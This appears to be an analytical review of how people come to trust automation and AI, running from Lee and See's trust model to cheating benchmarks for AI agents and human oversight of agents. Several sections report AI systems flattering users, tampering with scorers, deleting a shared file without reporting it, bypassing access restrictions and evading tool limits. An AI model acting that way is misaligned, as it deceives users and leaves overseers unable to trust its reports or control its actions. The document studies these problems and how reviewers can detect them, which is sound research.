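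Doctors would sometimes do better with the simpler system. Suppose a clinic has 800 routine cases and 200 unusual ones, and its doctors alone would be right on 80% of each. A complex model is right on 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones. A simple model is right on only 92% and 40%, but doctors can tell from its rules which cases are unusual.

| How the doctors use the model | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
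|---|---|
| Accept everything from the simple model | 816 |
| Accept everything from the complex model | 880 |
| Use the simple model and take over all unusual cases | 896 |
| Use the complex model and take over all unusual cases | 920 |

If doctors cannot tell when the complex model is likely to fail, the simple model gives better results, but this advantage depends on their noticing the unusual cases. If they took over only half of those cases, the simple model would lead to 856 correct decisions, fewer than the complex model achieves alone. The complex model becomes the best choice if the clinic can identify the unusual cases another way, such as by testing the model on each kind of patient.

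The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that people can read rather than explain opaque ones afterward. She rejects the assumption that understandable models have to be less accurate, and wrote that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on data with meaningful features. Caruana's pneumonia work supports this. By 2015 his team had a model that added up a separate, readable curve for each feature, plus a few combinations of features, and it was about as accurate as the opaque methods they tested. Doctors could see the mistaken curve for asthma and correct it.

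Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of measurements such as age, blood pressure or previous convictions, where each column already means something to the user. It is weaker for images, sound and free text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so the model has to construct its own features, which people find hard to read. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and these did nearly as well as ordinary networks at tasks such as identifying birds. But nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does, so a company that wants a general chatbot can't choose a readable one.

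A readable model does not guarantee good judgement either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who could see the actual workings of a simple model for apartment prices were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

### Tests, audits and track records

If nobody can usefully describe how a system works, people can look for other grounds for trust. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of clinicians, quotes the view that rigorous validation is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Most of these other grounds are information about performance, even when people use them in place of information about process.

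| Substitute | Basis of trust it mainly supplies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test on past cases | Performance | Errors that the test data share with the training data |
| Separate accuracy tests for each kind of case | Performance in context | Kinds of case that nobody thought to separate |
| Changing one input and watching the output | Some process | Inputs that nobody changed |
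| Audit of the data, development and instructions | Purpose and some process | What the network learned from the data |
| Track record in use | Performance | New software or new kinds of patient |

Users may already base their trust mainly on performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, whose trust was more closely associated with how accurate they thought an AI was than with how well they felt they understood it. The survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, so it cannot show that perceived accuracy caused the trust.

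An audit differs from the other substitutes because most users will never read it. They trust the system because they trust the auditor, which is reasonable if the auditor is competent and independent. But knowing that a tool passed an audit does not help a radiologist decide whether to rely on it for a particular X-ray, unless the audit identified the kinds of X-ray on which the tool fails.

Changing one input at a time is the closest substitute for an explanation. Engineers could digitally remove the chest tube from an X-ray and see whether the tool still finds a collapsed lung. In the pneumonia case, they could have given the neural network two identical patients, one with asthma and one without, and compared the predicted risks. That test would have exposed the error that an ordinary accuracy test missed. But someone would have needed to suspect asthma first, and the researchers suspected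 it only because they had read the simpler model's rules.

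## Purpose-based trust when behaviour is learned

A developer who cannot explain how a neural network works can still tell people what it is for. In Lee and See's model, knowing this purpose can support trust. They regard loyalty, benevolence and shared values as the most central elements of trust between people, and all three depend on intentions. Automation has no intentions of its own, so Lee and See rely on the idea that it reflects the intentions of its designers. They credit this idea to a 1994 work by Jens Rasmussen and two co-authors.

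A stated purpose can affect trust before people have seen much of a machine's performance, as it seems to have done for Muir and Moray's operators. In another study that Lee and See cite, people thought a television set that showed only news had better content than a general one.

Lee and See's premise assumes that automation does what its designers intended. This is nearly true of cruise control. Engineers choose a two-second gap and write a rule to keep it. The car may fail to keep that gap in fog, but it will not start keeping a different one that nobody chose. The premise also assumes that the designers' aims fit the user's. A navigation app whose maker takes money from shops violates that assumption, whether or not it uses machine learning.

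Machine learning mainly threatens the assumption that the system does what its designers meant. Rogero (2026) explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that training reinforces whatever scores well on some measure, and that most measures are substitutes for what people want. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing a test for working code. A system is "reward hacking" when it gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

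### Three things "purpose" can mean

For an AI system, "purpose" can mean what the developer says it is for, what the company deploying it gains from its use, or what training has made it tend to do. Lee and See's notion of purpose covers the first two, since it includes both intended use and goodwill towards the user. They did not need to treat learned tendencies separately, because the designers of automation such as a pump controller decide directly how it behaves.

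These three things did not match in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, none of which the company had intended.

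OpenAI had published principles for its models' behaviour, called the Model Spec. But it also trained GPT‑4o using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explains that its changes weakened the primary reward signal.

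Changing the weight given to each training signal can change a model's behaviour even when its written principles stay the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. In this invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while the signal based on user ratings scores them at 5 and 9. If the ratings count for a quarter of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.25 to 6.75. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5, and training then makes flattery more likely.

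The company's own gain is harder to trace. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. A company benefits when people like its chatbot and keep using it, even if what they like is bad for them. That doesn't mean OpenAI wanted the model to flatter people, and its quick withdrawal of the update suggests it didn't.

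| Meaning of purpose | In the GPT-4o update | How a user could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer says the system is for | Helping users according to the Model Spec | Published principles and instructions |
| What the deploying company gains | Satisfied users who return | Prices, advertising and other sources of income |
| What training has made the system tend to do | Flatter users and validate their feelings | Tests of its behaviour |

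OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer here. But when a shop builds a sales assistant on another company's model, customers have two companies' aims to consider, as well as what the model learned in training.

### Measuring what agents tend to do

Several groups have measured how often AI agents cheat on the multi-step tasks they carry out with little supervision. The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a reward hacking test with results for 20 models, and the test's main measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

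Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

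| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but large differences are unlikely to be. Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, though the company presumably wanted none of them to cheat. A user who knew only the developer's intentions could not have predicted that range. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

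The UK government's AI Security Institute checked whether models cheated in its cybersecurity tests by going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibited. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another language model checked the records and may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated, and that when researchers asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking a model about its own conduct is therefore a poor way to learn how it tends to behave.

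Rules against cheating can reduce it without eliminating it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under some anti-cheating instructions, although this may be noise, because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions.

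Agents have also acted in unintended ways outside the systems set up to test them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

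IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. These cases show that such behaviour can reach real organisations, but they cannot show how often it happens.

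### Whether a cheating rate describes purpose or performance

Gray Swan's figures are claims about performance, because anyone with complete logs of its runs could check them. Still, a cheating rate gives information that a success rate leaves out. In Kouremetis's study, under the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A buyer who saw only the pass rate would not know what the agents do when the score and the user's real goal differ, which is close to what people want to know when they ask about someone's motives.

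Users have good reason to want more than a record of past performance. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust based only on such a record "naïve", because users must assume that the future will resemble the past. A cheating rate would give them some grounds for that assumption if it revealed a stable tendency.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that an agent's tendency to cheat can depend heavily on circumstances. In experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models, agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, and 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat.

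The effect also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a different problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that tests one agent alone and then deploys a team of them could therefore get a very misleading estimate of how often they cheat.

Some of this evidence fits better under process, whose human counterpart is integrity, than under purpose, whose counterpart is benevolence. An employee who falsifies a report to meet her manager's target may wish the manager well and still lack integrity. Similarly, the problem in the more serious cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 was how its models pursued the assigned aim. Anthropic found that the models pursued nothing beyond the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop the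 task, and never tried to hide evidence of what they had done.

Other behaviour comes closer to a conflict of purpose. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" on its Alignment Science Blog for cases in which a model pursues "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Flattery falls in between, because the chatbot still answers the question but puts the user's approval ahead of her interests.

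A cheating rate is best seen as performance information from which people can infer a tendency to cheat, much as they infer a colleague's character from what she does. The inference is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble the work. Lee and See's advice to show how past performance depended on the situation therefore applies to cheating too. A company should want separate rates for agents working alone and in teams, and for tasks with and without explicit rules.

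### Trusting a machine or the people behind it

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust AI, whatever its tendencies. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) criticises a European Commission expert group for proposing that people establish a relationship of trust with AI. On affective accounts of trust, the trusted party must be capable of emotion, and on normative accounts, others must be able to hold it responsible. AI meets neither condition, but it does satisfy what Ryan calls the rational account. He argues that this account describes a form of reliance rather than trust.

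*Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats "trusting" an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. On this view, trusting someone means being ready to feel betrayed by them, and only people can be accountable for a betrayal.

Trusting a machine's developers instead of the machine is sensible when they control what it does, but their control over learned behaviour is incomplete. A ChatGPT user in April 2025 could have been right about OpenAI's good intentions and still received flattery. At most, she could have trusted the company to notice the problem and correct it. Developers may also not have earned trust. *Before and beyond trust*, an article on medical AI, argues that trust requires goodwill, and that asking the public to trust companies that have repeatedly given it reasons for doubt can be counterproductive.

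The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp defend the idea of trustworthy AI. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they hold that something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that an AI's obligations come from its functions. Designers' intentions create some functions, and a history of successful performance creates others. Goodwill can increase trustworthiness but is not necessary for it.

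*Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, points out that people ordinarily think they trust a well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's battered one. Anyone who thinks only people can be trusted has to explain why this way of thinking is so common if it is mistaken.

GPT-4o's flattery is an awkward case for Simion and Kelp's account. If high scores in training count as successful performance, then pleasing users may have become one of the chatbot's functions, in conflict with the function its designers intended. Simion and Kelp would need to say which function takes priority before a user could judge whether the chatbot was trustworthy.

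Part of the dispute is about words. Ryan uses "reliance" for confidence that a technology will perform, which is close to what Lee and See call trust, whereas they use "reliance" for the act of relying on it. Ryan could accept most of their account of performance by changing the terms. The disagreement over purpose is harder to resolve, because Lee and See include benevolence in purpose and a machine has no goodwill.

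Lee and See suggested that people may ascribe motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech. Chatbots fit that description well. But people do not treat machines entirely like other people. In Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan's pasteurisation experiment, participants who thought others saw them as less trustworthy were more likely to delegate to a partner they believed was human, but this had no effect on whether they delegated to automation.

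A model that predicts when people will accept a chatbot's advice therefore has to include the motives they think it has, even if Ryan is right that it has none. Suppose a user believes that a chatbot praised her business plan because it cares about her success. That belief helps explain why she trusts the praise too much, and a designer who wants her trust to be appropriate should try to correct the belief. Telling her that the developer trained the chatbot partly on users' approval would probably help more than telling her that its purpose is to be helpful.

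## What later AI trust research kept and what it changed

Lee and See wrote mainly about autopilots, ships and process plants, but researchers who study trust in AI now cite their paper more than any other work. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,156 papers that measured people's trust in AI, and 299 of them (25.9%) cited Lee and See. A 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots came next with 16.4%, followed by Mayer and colleagues' 1995 article with 14.5%.

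Citation counts for the paper vary by database. Exaly's publication list *John D Lee*, dated 1 February 2024, splits the paper into two records with 2,527 and 1,057 citations, or 3,584 in total if no citing work is counted in both. The ranking site AcademicInfluence gives 3,459 on its undated page *John D. Lee*.

Far fewer papers use the definition. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed experiments on decisions that people make with AI advice. In their *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, the most common definition describes trust as an attitude and is credited jointly to Lee and See and to Lee and Moray. Only nine papers (11.25%) used it, and five used the definition from Mayer and colleagues. The percentages imply a total of 80 papers, but the list contains only 24 uses of any definition, so about 70% of the papers apparently did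 not define trust.

### What researchers took from the paper

Later research has adopted Lee and See's definition of trust and the idea of calibration more widely than the rest of their model. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) use both in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 publications. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) quotes the definition in full and describes calibration as a central concern of research on robots.

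*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that researchers mostly cite Lee and See for calibration, resolution and specificity, and less for their model of how context, the automation and people's thinking affect trust. This suggests that the analytic, analogical and affective processes have had less influence. It also suggests that resolution and specificity have been more influential than the surveys' emphasis on calibration implies.

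Some researchers may be studying resolution under the name of calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues included a study in their survey of trust calibration if, for example, it checked whether people trusted a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. This tests resolution, but people could pass while trusting both systems far too much.

Researchers also still use performance, process and purpose, though they do not always credit Lee and See. Wischnewski and colleagues reasonably attribute the three to Lee and Moray's 1992 study, but they describe process as how well people understand a system's workings, whereas Lee and See meant whether those workings suit the situation. Klatt and colleagues use the three bases to explain why engineers did not have high trust in an AI agent's design documents, even though the documents scored close to the maximum for quality.

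Few researchers have tested the theory. Benk and colleagues read the 128 most cited papers in their collection and found that only six had hypotheses based on a theory of trust. In 56, the researchers used no theoretical model, and in 88 they measured trust only once. A single measurement cannot show whether trust and reliance feed back on each other.

### Trust that a system's trustworthiness causes

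In 2021 Alon Jacovi and colleagues redefined trust in AI in terms of contracts, their word for what a person expects a system to uphold. A radiologist might trust an X-ray tool to work as well on bedside X-rays as on others but not to keep patients' data private. Naming the contract specifies what the person trusts the system to do, much as functional specificity does in Lee and See's model.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes the usual test, in which experimenters change how trustworthy a system is and measure whether people rely on it more or less.

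Warranted trust and calibrated trust can differ, although Wischnewski and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. If a user assumes that every nature app is right 75% of the time, and hers happens to be, her trust is well calibrated. But it is not warranted, because she would trust the app just as much if it got worse. Another user's trust is warranted but poorly calibrated if she always underestimates the app's accuracy by ten points but her estimate rises and falls with it. Warranted trust is therefore closer to good resolution, but it also requires that the system's capability cause the changes in trust.

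Benk and Sokol raise the broader problem that calibration needs a right answer to compare the AI's output with. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the path, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. She takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's answer was justified, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

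Lee and See's model can explain much of this case. They define trust in relation to a person's goals, and the hiker's goals included getting down safely. She had good reason to trust the tool to compare distances, but not to choose a safe route in a storm. If she didn't notice the difference, her trust lacked functional specificity.

Benk and Sokol's argument is stronger when nobody can say, even afterwards, what the right answer was, or when the AI changes what the person wants. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether to become a teacher or an engineer, and the conversation changes what she values in a job. She can check what it told her about salaries, but the recommendation itself has no success rate. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people work out their goals and options in such cases. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, such as most of those Lee and See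 wrote about.

### From relying on automation to cooperating with it

John D. Lee had doubts about the 2004 definition of trust that he wrote with See. In slides for *Trust, Control, and Communication in the Transport Network* (2019), he quoted it and then asked about "incidental users" and networks of people and technology. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a self-driving car is an incidental user because she has to deal with the automation without having chosen to use it.

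In a review published online in 2021, Erin Chiou and Lee proposed a relational account of trust. They argued that people would increasingly work alongside automation instead of supervising it, because automation was becoming more capable and organisations less hierarchical. They concluded that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, by making automation that responds to people, rather than try to maximise trust or even calibrate it.

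An earlier experiment shows the kind of situation they had in mind. In *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, a dissertation that Lee supervised, Chiou (2016) used a microworld with two hospitals. A participant scheduled patients in one hospital and a software agent ran the other. Each could ask the other for staff, and the other could accept or refuse.

In the first experiment, 36 people worked with both a highly cooperative agent and a less cooperative one, and half of them started with the highly cooperative agent. Each session began slowly and then became busy. The two hospitals together treated fewer patients when the agent was less cooperative. In a second experiment, the busy period came first. Across both experiments, people gave more staff to the cooperative agent.

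However, on Chiou's measure of reciprocity, people in the first experiment returned the less cooperative agent's favours but not the cooperative agent's. The difference in patients treated is also hard to interpret. A cooperative agent lends more staff, so the pair might treat more patients even if the participant behaved the same way with both agents.

Chiou then tested another 50 people in a version where each side could give staff without first agreeing to a request. The hospitals gave each other more staff than under the earlier rules, and their joint scores were higher. This suggests that the rules of an exchange matter as well as the agent's behaviour, but the two versions were tested in separate studies with different interfaces.

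Chiou and John D. Lee's relational account has four elements, which the hospitals can illustrate:

| Element | What it could mean for the two hospitals |
|---|---|
| Decision situation | Who has spare staff, and whose patients will wait if they lend them |
| Semiotics (how people interpret signs) | Whether a refusal means that the agent is short of staff or unwilling to help |
| Interaction sequence | Whether the agent helped the last time the participant was busy |
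| Strategy | Whether each side lends freely or only after the other has lent |

The 2004 model partly covers this, since its feedback loop describes how trust changes over repeated interactions, and purpose covers whether the automation is meant to serve the user's interests. But the model mainly describes a person deciding whether to use automation, and a pump controller makes no requests of its operator. In the hospital task, the agent does make requests, and each side's actions affect what the other can do next.

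The relational account can therefore explain failures that calibration misses. Suppose the agent refuses every request for staff. The participant soon learns not to count on it, so her trust is well calibrated, but both hospitals may still treat fewer patients than they could. The remedy is to change how the agent negotiates, since her trust is already correct.

### Whether responsivity can be measured

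A designer who follows the relational account needs to know what counts as responsive. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, given particular goals. They knew of no instrument for assessing it in machines, so they began to develop one with five draft criteria. The last column of this table gives the closest, though only approximate, matches in the 2004 model.

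| Criterion | What the machine should do | Nearest part of the 2004 model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the information, time and equipment it needs, and report promptly when it does not | Performance |
| Human-centred | Anticipate the person's needs and notice when she misses a signal | None |
| Collaboration | Make the division of work clear, and take the initiative when appropriate | None |
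| Contextualisation | Monitor its surroundings and changes in its own capabilities | Process |
| Prioritisation | Put shared goals first when they conflict with the person's own | Purpose |

The two criteria without a match are the clearest additions to Lee and See's model. Both are about how the machine adapts to a particular person, while the 2004 guidelines are mainly about what a display should show the user.

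Prioritisation makes responsivity harder to measure. If the hospital agent refuses to lend a nurse because its own patients are more urgent, it may be serving the shared goal, but the participant may well find it unresponsive. A questionnaire about how responsive it seemed would then mismeasure its responsivity. Researchers would have to decide what the shared goal required independently of the participant's ratings.

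To check the criteria, Chiou and Jessica Lee searched for relevant studies, found 2,981 titles and prioritized 315 of them. They report substantial support for all five criteria, although some of the finer points had much more support than others. This support does not show that machines that meet the criteria lead to better teamwork. They planned to turn the criteria into a scoring rubric and test it with people.

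Until such a test succeeds, designers have a direction to work in but no general target. They can measure joint results, such as how many patients two hospitals treat, but they can't tell from a low score whether the agent refused too many requests, explained its refusals badly or offered help too late.

### Aiming for enough trust

A simpler alternative is to aim for enough trust for the task. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, call this "satisficing" trust, which the team keeps at a "good enough" level. They write about people and robots working together in dangerous places, such as firefighters searching a building.

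Webb and Hunt emphasise that the amount of trust a team needs can change during a mission. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it survey a building alone. If the robot finds a civilian who needs help, someone has to decide whether it should continue the survey or help with the evacuation. The firefighter may not trust the robot with that decision and can take control instead. Taking control reduces how much trust the task requires without changing how much the firefighter trusts the robot.

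Their approach suggests a different response to each combination of capability and trust:

| Robot's capability for the task | Team's trust in the robot | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Sufficient | Carry on, even if trust and capability are not equal |
| Sufficient | Too low | Build or repair trust, or give people more control |
| Too low | Sufficient | Reduce trust, or give people more control |
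| Too low | Too low | Give people more control or reassign the task |

The first row shows the main difference from calibration. Lee and See would count any gap between trust and capability as an error, but a small gap may not change what the team does, as in the nature app example.

The third row shows that the team still has to know what the robot can do. Without that knowledge, a commander who wants to finish the mission could mistake justified doubts for a lack of trust and try to remove them. Aiming for enough trust therefore allows looser calibration but still requires some.

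Webb and Hunt also want robots to estimate trust during a mission, from signs such as where people look or how closely people and robots move together. These signs would have to show whether trust was above the level the task required, which is harder than showing that it had risen or fallen.

Deciding in advance who controls what depends less on such measurements. Webb and Hunt recommend agreeing before a mission on when people will take over from the robots. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a similar proposal for AI agents, in which an organisation decides before deployment what it may delegate to them, with how much authority and under what oversight.

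### Overseeing agents

People can calibrate their trust in an agent only if they can tell how well it is performing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents weakens the skills people need for this. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

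With AI agents, according to Mitchell and colleagues, the problem develops as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, actions and text faster than people can review them.
2. People have to approve so many steps that they stop paying close attention.
3. They do less of the underlying work themselves and become worse at spotting mistakes.
4. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training may favour whatever tired reviewers approve.

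This is a problem for calibration, although Mitchell and colleagues do not present it as an objection to Lee and See. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of its tasks, and its reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes, so she sees one in 4% of tasks. A year later, she catches only 20% of the mistakes and sees one in 1% of tasks. The agent has not improved, but it seems four times as reliable to her. If she never learns of the mistakes she missed, her trust will rise as her skill falls, even if she adjusts it carefully to everything she sees.

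*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides evidence that people can misjudge how well they oversee AI agents. Its 36 participants checked agents' work, including code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but still missed some hidden defects, either because they hadn't produced the evidence that would have exposed them or because they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same for every task, although they were much better at finding defects in some tasks than in others.

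There is less evidence that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' reports of losing focus, along with research on other uses of AI. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that experienced reviewers miss more bugs. A convincing test would follow the same reviewers for months and give them comparable mistakes to find at the start and the end.

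Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise while it works. That is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a record of accept and reject decisions looks the same whether someone checked the work or simply approved it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, which would let a company measure how well its reviewers are doing. If the reviewer in the example caught four of 20 planted errors, the company could estimate that she also catches about 20% of real ones. Since she sees a mistake in 1% of tasks, the true share of tasks with mistakes would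 be about 5%. These estimates are sound only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, and that they regularly do some of the work without AI. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge their staff. A reviewer who expects this may reject good work to avoid missing a planted error, and her record would then make the agent look worse than it is.
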